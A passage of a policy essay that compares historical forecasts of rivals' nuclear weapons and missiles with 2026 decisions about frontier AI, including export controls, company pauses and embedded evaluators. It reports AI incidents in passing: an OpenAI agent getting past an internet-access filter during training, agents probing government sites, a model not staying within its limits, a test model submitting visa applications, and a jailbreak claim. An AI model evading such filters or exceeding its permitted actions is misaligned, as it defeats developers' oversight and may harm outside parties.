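The CIA had the easiest task because it made its forecast only two months before the test. Bethe and Seitz forecast several years ahead without secret intelligence about the Soviet Union, yet their error was less than half the CIA's.

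They also described how long the work takes once a country seriously tries, and by that measure they were even more accurate. The Soviet Union began its full-scale effort in August 1945 and needed four years. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later.

Some of the government's secret knowledge misled it. Groves knew that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, as Ord reports, and he expected a shortage to hold the Soviets back. But low-grade ore was plentiful, and uranium the Soviets seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The intelligence agencies had also heard that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the ...". If true, this was a sign of how much pressure the project was under as well as how slow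 it was.

According to *JOE-1* (2009), a history of how the Americans detected the test, the analysts also didn't yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime bomb project. Knowing this would have helped them. *Notes on Dark Sun* describes how Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet work, used American documents to check his own team's results. Ord adds that espionage corrected a basic Soviet mistake in reactor design in 1943. Bethe and Seitz didn't know about the spies either, but their forecast didn't depend on the project's secrets being kept.

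Poor organisation accounts for some of the failure. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a history published by the agency itself, reports that the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was isolated from the rest of the government and that every investigation of it was critical. On 20 September 1949, the office's analysts produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the test. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the mistake to the analysts' limited contact with scientific intelligence.

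The case counts against the view that officials judge rivals better than technical experts do, but it doesn't refute that view, because scientists disagreed among themselves and a better-run agency might have done better. Officials were much better at detecting the rival's test than at predicting it, and no group of physicists could have detected it alone. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence staff ran a system for collecting radioactive particles from the air, and used it to discover the test within weeks. They then asked a panel that included Oppenheimer to confirm what the particles meant.

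Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up. His fear was justified. The National Security Archive lists the Soviet bomb among the causes of NSC 68, a US government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. The Soviet bomb also reopened the question of whether the US should build a much larger weapon.

### The hydrogen bomb

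A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen fuel, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. American scientists had considered the idea since 1942 without finding a workable design. In October 1949 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond to the Soviet test with an intensive effort to build one. The commission asked for the opinion of its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer.

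The committee reported on 30 October. It thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But all eight members present opposed such an effort and recommended more work on atomic bombs instead. They gave their reasons in two annexes.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the first, which stated that "a super bomb should never be produced". They feared that it could become a weapon of genocide, because its power had no natural limit and it would mainly be useful against cities. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building the weapon, and that if the Soviets used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

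Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the second. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but opposed it less absolutely. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a rival would have to test the weapon and the Americans could probably detect the test.

The members were experts on whether the bomb would work and what it would do, but neither they nor anyone else in Washington had special knowledge of Soviet plans. American intelligence had no solid evidence of Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb, although a group that included Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov had been working on one since 1948. Supporters of the bomb based their case on what the Soviets were capable of, and the first Soviet atomic test had just made it hard to argue that they were slow.

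The commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. Truman then asked for advice from the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who had opposed the bomb. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. By one participant's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

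Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. A fuller question would have been how much the United States would lose by waiting for evidence that they were close. According to both of the committee's annexes, it would lose little because it already had many atomic bombs and could detect a Soviet test.

Klaus Fuchs's confession probably didn't influence Truman's decision of 31 January, though many people associate the two. Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviets, confessed to British investigators in the last week of January, but Truman seems to have heard about it only after announcing his decision. The confession did add to the pressure for an all-out programme, which the military chiefs requested in late February and Truman approved on 10 March.

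Fuchs's confession was less alarming than it appeared, because he knew about the hydrogen bomb design that Los Alamos had studied up to 1946, and new calculations in 1950 showed that this design would almost certainly fail. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The advisers had therefore overestimated the time needed, though they were right to doubt the earlier design.

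### Would waiting have been safe?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed the committee's advice without endangering itself. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and yielded about 400 kilotons. They didn't test a true multistage hydrogen bomb, comparable in principle to the American one, until November 1955.

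The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to its own first test. If it had waited for the August 1953 test before starting and then taken just as long, it would have finished in May 1956, about half a year after the Soviet success. York thought that the Americans could have closed most of this gap because they would have continued their research in the meantime. They also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, tested in November 1952, that was over 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With a large stock of such weapons, they would have lost little militarily by being second for a short time.

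Sakharov disagreed with the hope behind the Fermi and Rabi proposal. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential, would have developed it whatever the Americans did, and would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness to exploit. Sakharov was in a good position to know how Soviet leaders thought about the project, though he was not present when Stalin made decisions.

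His testimony weakens the case for a mutual pledge much more than it weakens York's argument, because York already assumes that the Soviets go ahead on their actual schedule. If American restraint had slowed them down at all, waiting would have been even safer.

A stronger objection to York is that he knew when the Soviet tests had taken place, which Truman could not have known in January 1950. Truman was relying on agencies that had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years. If they had been as wrong about the hydrogen bomb, the first sign of a Soviet one might have been a test of a finished weapon rather than the weaker device of 1953. York can reply that the American atomic stockpile would still have deterred an attack, but neither side of the debate had much evidence about how the Soviets would have behaved.

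Teller also argued that the country would not have kept its best physicists working on a weapon the government had decided not to build. If he was right, the American research that York expected to continue would have slowed, and 33 months might not have been enough.

York's case is persuasive about what would probably have happened, but it doesn't show that Truman was careless to reject the advice. It does suggest that he could have asked for a plan to continue research, watch for Soviet tests and reconsider after one. As events turned out, this would have delayed the United States by a few months. The officials who advised him spent little time on this option.

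### The missile gap

The last case is almost entirely about knowledge of a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The US intelligence agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimates changed dramatically over four years.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
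|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Historians now think the Soviets had about four launchers ready for use in 1961, apart from those at their test site. The February 1960 forecast, made only a year and a half ahead, was therefore at least 35 times too high. Even the corrected estimate was probably more than twice the true number.

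The early figures described how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if Soviet leaders wanted as many as possible. Soviet engineers could build ICBMs, but their first model was huge and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. American analysts learned a good deal about range and reliability from technical evidence from missile tests, but nothing about the decision to wait.

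President Eisenhower had evidence that most of his critics lacked. Between July 1956 and May 1960, American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union about two dozen times. Their photographs showed the missile test centre but no ICBM bases elsewhere. Eisenhower doubted the alarming forecasts of Soviet missile strength and resisted demands for a much larger missile programme. He could not explain why in public without admitting to the flights, so Senator John F. Kennedy and others were able to campaign on the "missile gap" in 1960.

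The photographs were inconclusive because the planes had covered only about 15% of the country. Eisenhower approved each flight himself and allowed few, for fear of provoking the Soviets. Air Force analysts could reasonably say that the missing bases were in the other 85%. Groves had faced much the same problem in 1944, when British agents reported seeing no German bomb project.

Satellite photographs settled the matter. In August 1960 the first successful Corona mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. After further missions in the summer of 1961, the agencies could examine most of the places where ICBM bases might be, and they found very few bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had also told them that the force was small. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In October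 the government made the American lead public in a speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

### Whose estimates were highest?

The armed services' dissents in the joint estimates closely followed their interests. The Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs and would get most of the money for closing a gap, generally gave the highest figures. In June 1961 it thought the Soviets had about 120 launchers, and in September, after the satellite photographs, it still thought they had about 50. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, argued in June that the Soviets had only a few.

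This fits the theory of biased advice. A president who knew nothing about missiles could have predicted which service would give the highest number. The Army and the Navy turned out to be right, but low figures also suited them, so he would have needed some independent reason to think they were less biased before trusting them over the Air Force.

Interests also don't fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA didn't buy missiles and its own figures were far too high until 1961. Its analysts had failed to predict the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, and Sputnik had shocked the public in 1957, so they had good reason to fear another underestimate. They also shared the Air Force's assumption that a country able to build a decisive weapon quickly would do so.

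Correcting the estimate changed policy less than one might expect. Kennedy learned soon after taking office that the missile gap was doubtful, and his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters so in February 1961. The administration still expanded its missile programmes that spring and continued to build after September. Like the atomic bomb project in 1944, the programmes had started out of fear of a rival but had gained other supporters by the time that fear went away.

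### How much four cases can support

These cases are famous partly because someone made a dramatic mistake or faced a dramatic choice. Roughly correct estimates that led to routine decisions are less likely to have been studied. We therefore can't infer from these cases how often governments misjudge rivals, or how often technical experts do better. The cases also overlap, since the same few scientists and officials appear in three of them, and the surprise of 1949 influenced both of the later decisions.

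Past weapons decisions can show what is possible. Outsiders who understood the technology once forecast a rival's progress better than an intelligence agency did, so officials do not always know more about rivals. Estimates of rivals have also been wrong in both directions. Americans overestimated the German bomb project and the Soviet missile force, but most of the US government underestimated Soviet progress toward a first bomb. A decision-maker who lowered every estimate to correct for threat inflation would have been even more wrong about the Soviet bomb in 1949.

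Almost all of the danger came from what people might do with the finished weapons. Atmospheric ignition was an exception, because a single test could have caused the disaster whatever anyone intended. Of these episodes, it is the closest to the fear that an AI system might escape its developers' control. It is also the one where physicists could calculate an answer from well-understood forces, and no comparable calculation exists for the behaviour of a new AI model. The ignition case is therefore better evidence about who gets consulted than about whether experts will be right.

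In the other decisions, scientists' technical knowledge didn't give them special authority over the main question. Oppenheimer's committee knew more than Truman about whether a hydrogen bomb would work, but its strongest objections were moral and political. An AI laboratory warning of a danger that comes from its own model is in a different position, because its engineers may have the best evidence about both the harm and how the model works.

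The American government also controlled both kinds of knowledge. It employed or cleared the physicists, owned the laboratories and ran the spy planes. If it failed to combine the two, the reason was secrecy, rivalry between agencies or lack of interest, and a president could have ordered the physicists and intelligence officers to talk to each other. A president can't do this as easily when a private company has the test records and commercial reasons to withhold them. But the government could also silence its scientists. Rotblat had to conceal why he left, and the public could not read the advisory committee's report until the 1970s. Employees of a private laboratory are freer to leave and explain why.

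The methods that eventually produced the right answers about rivals' weapons also wouldn't work as well for AI. An atomic explosion leaves radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, and ICBM bases in 1961 were large enough for satellites to photograph. A satellite can find a large data centre, but its photographs can't show how capable the models inside have become.

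## Who decides now, and what do they know?

The United States had no licensing system for AI models in 2026. Companies made most decisions to advance AI themselves, and the government intervened under laws written for other purposes.

### The June export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

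The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the finding came from Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models.

Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyberattack skills.

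On this account, one finding about technical risk led Commerce to overrule a company that knew far more about the model. But the account is Anthropic's own, and the company had a product with hundreds of millions of users to defend. Officials may also have known something they left out of the letter. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) describes concern in Washington that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia could misuse such models. Officials could have known how much a foreign agency would gain from a jailbreak that looks trivial to an engineer, and Anthropic would have had no way to check this.

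Part of the government had already tested Fable before the release. It isn't clear whether the officials who wrote the order consulted those testers.

Commerce eased the suspension on 26 June, when it let selected organisations use Mythos again, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce therefore stopped the models before it got a regular supply of technical information, whereas the voluntary 30-day reviews that President Trump had ordered early in June would have provided information first.

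The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Anthropic went further than OpenAI in wanting the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair process "grounded in technical facts". LawAI, a legal research institute, also objects to the government acting without due process for the company, under powers not designed for frontier AI. It wants Congress to replace those powers.

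### The companies' own pauses

In August and September the companies stopped some of their own work, mostly because of evidence that only they had.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

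The widest pause came after an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during a training run on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government sites.

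A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). No outsider could easily have made this decision, because the relevant tests were OpenAI's own. By 19 November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). OpenAI may have fixed the problem in those seven weeks, or it may have felt it could not wait any longer. Its test records would be the best evidence of which happened.

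These decisions count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long delay. Most of the pauses lasted weeks, and they came after incidents that had already publicly embarrassed the companies. The companies gave reasons related to technical risk, so it's hard to tell what they believed about their rivals or whether those beliefs affected how long they waited.

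Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident had prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted to secure the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also begun to keep each new frontier model out of research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. It made these choices in the month it first sold shares to the public. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the delay. Anthropic couldn't see what Google had not yet released.

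### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

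Clayton, the Force's chairman, oversees the country's intelligence agencies, so he has access to whatever secret information the government holds about foreign rivals. His sources on technical risk are less obvious. The biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* show that he earned an undergraduate degree in engineering before becoming a lawyer and chairing the financial markets regulator. Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a lawyer. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, which gives him technical staff to call on. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

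The Force first met on 15 October and adopted a charter that runs for 120 days. The charter ends on 12 February 2027 counting from the meeting, or on 1 February counting from Trump's announcement. The members set up three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that they also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, and that David Sacks, a technology investor, will lead it. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

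The Force could get technical risk knowledge from this study and from the laboratories. Officials can learn from a general study which dangers to worry about, but not whether a particular model is safe to release next week. GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon all came out within five weeks of the first meeting.

For information about particular models, the Force will therefore depend mainly on what companies report. Michael's committee is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That same week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such warnings would help officials understand what has gone wrong, but officials would learn less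 from them about models that haven't yet caused trouble. CAISI could fill some of that gap with its own tests, as far as its small budget allows.

The Force also has no new power to stop a model. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, and that the Force is relying on current law to influence the companies. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with him. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI. Those targets do not include a laboratory that takes a dangerous step lawfully and in good faith.

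### Arrangements that could join the two

Five days before he created the Force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord should bring more technical evidence to company boards and auditors. Clayton leads the working group implementing the accord, so some of that evidence might reach an official who also reads intelligence about rivals.

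Embedded evaluators would see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The terms of two of these pilots are public. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the group may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment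 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of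 assessors and its decision to admit them voluntarily, but agreed that their access did not meet Altman's pledge.

An evaluator with full access to OpenAI would still learn only what one company knows. Evaluators working inside several companies, or a public testing body, could compare those companies if the companies let them combine what they learned. They would still need clearances to learn the government's secrets.

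OpenAI has also begun to publish a measure of progress that doesn't require an outsider on site. The measure is the perplexity of its base models (models that have finished only the first stage of training), which is lower when they predict the next piece of text better. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested the measure could help pace frontier AI development. If every company published it before releasing a model, each would learn something about its rivals' hidden progress. They would have to use the same test text and a common unit, because the figure depends on how a model splits text into pieces. In the race models, such openness could make companies more or less careful, depending on how decisive a small lead is.

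Security clearances would move information the other way, from the government to the laboratories. Anthropic asked for them in its recommendations for the US AI Action Plan in March 2025, along with classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies. It wanted the channels for intelligence about threats, which are also the focus of the House chairmen's proposals for sharing information. A company could learn from such intelligence who is trying to steal its model, but not how close a Chinese competitor is. If officials did brief laboratories on Chinese competitors, many AI researchers couldn't attend, because they are foreign and clearances normally require American citizenship. Such restrictions can be awkward, as when the June order barred some of Anthropic's employees from their own company's models.

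The government and companies have managed to warn the public about a shared technical danger at the same time. Around the start of December, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on advances in code-breaking, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies issued one too. Both groups urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. It probably helped that nobody had to give up a lead or reveal much about their models or sources.

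The last arrangement is between rivals. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Americans would learn something about both technical risk and Chinese progress from a report that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control. That gives each government a reason to report less than it knows. Governments also can't use an incident channel to confirm that the other side has slowed down, the news that would do most to sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

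### Britain and China

The British government has technical knowledge but little power to decide. AISI tests many of the most capable models, but the companies take part voluntarily. The government's September update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, and for a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). For now, AISI can influence an American company's decision only by persuading the company or the American government.

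The state's power to decide is much clearer in China. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register before launch, though these checks have focused on content, and outsiders know little about who could stop a training run. In September the head of China's state security wrote about the danger of runaway AI, so the official responsible for much of the country's foreign intelligence is at least aware of the concern. His government may also know a lot about American models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that China is stealing model weights. If so, it would have more extensive access to them than the US government has, and could test American models for their dangers as well as their capabilities.

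### Who people think should decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and thinks it should. He argues that a start-up can't protect such a system from foreign spies and shouldn't control something so important militarily. He also thinks a secure lead would be good for safety because it would give the country time to work on it. Clayton has also spoken of the risk of not being first, though someone can want the country to lead and still leave companies in charge.

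Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that proposals for government control depend entirely on the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules to protect large companies that can afford the lawyers. He is criticizing Amodei's plan for regulation, but a government that ran the whole project would need even more trust. Aschenbrenner could answer that elected officials, unlike company executives, are at least accountable to voters.

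Few people argue that companies should decide entirely alone. The case for leaving them in the lead is that they know their systems best and can act quickly, as they did when they paused work in August and September. Amodei adds that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic's strategy also leads others to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think better practices justify a faster race.

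Amodei himself now wants companies to share the decision with the government. His proposed law would require companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block models that failed independent tests. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

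The advocacy group ARI has a similar plan, with private verifiers working under government supervision. Developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far AI was automating their own research, and the government could go to court to halt development or use of a system. These reports could warn officials early that a company was about to pull ahead, giving them intelligence about domestic rivals as well as technical risk knowledge.

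In July Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill of this general kind, the FRONTIER Act, on oversight, independent evaluation and reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trump opposes binding rules and could veto a bill that imposes them. After November's elections Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

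Others deny that a close rival justifies speed. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AI as capable as people in most tasks is not even in a powerful country's own interest. They think racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leave too little time for safety research to work. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. In their view, cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits with much less danger. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control.

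Amodei objects to a complete stop because he worries about authoritarian states, thinks a stop isn't feasible, and thinks AI could do a great deal of good. Much of this dispute is about how decisive winning would be, whether either country could control what it built, and whether China would keep an agreement. Better estimates of the current gap would not settle these questions.
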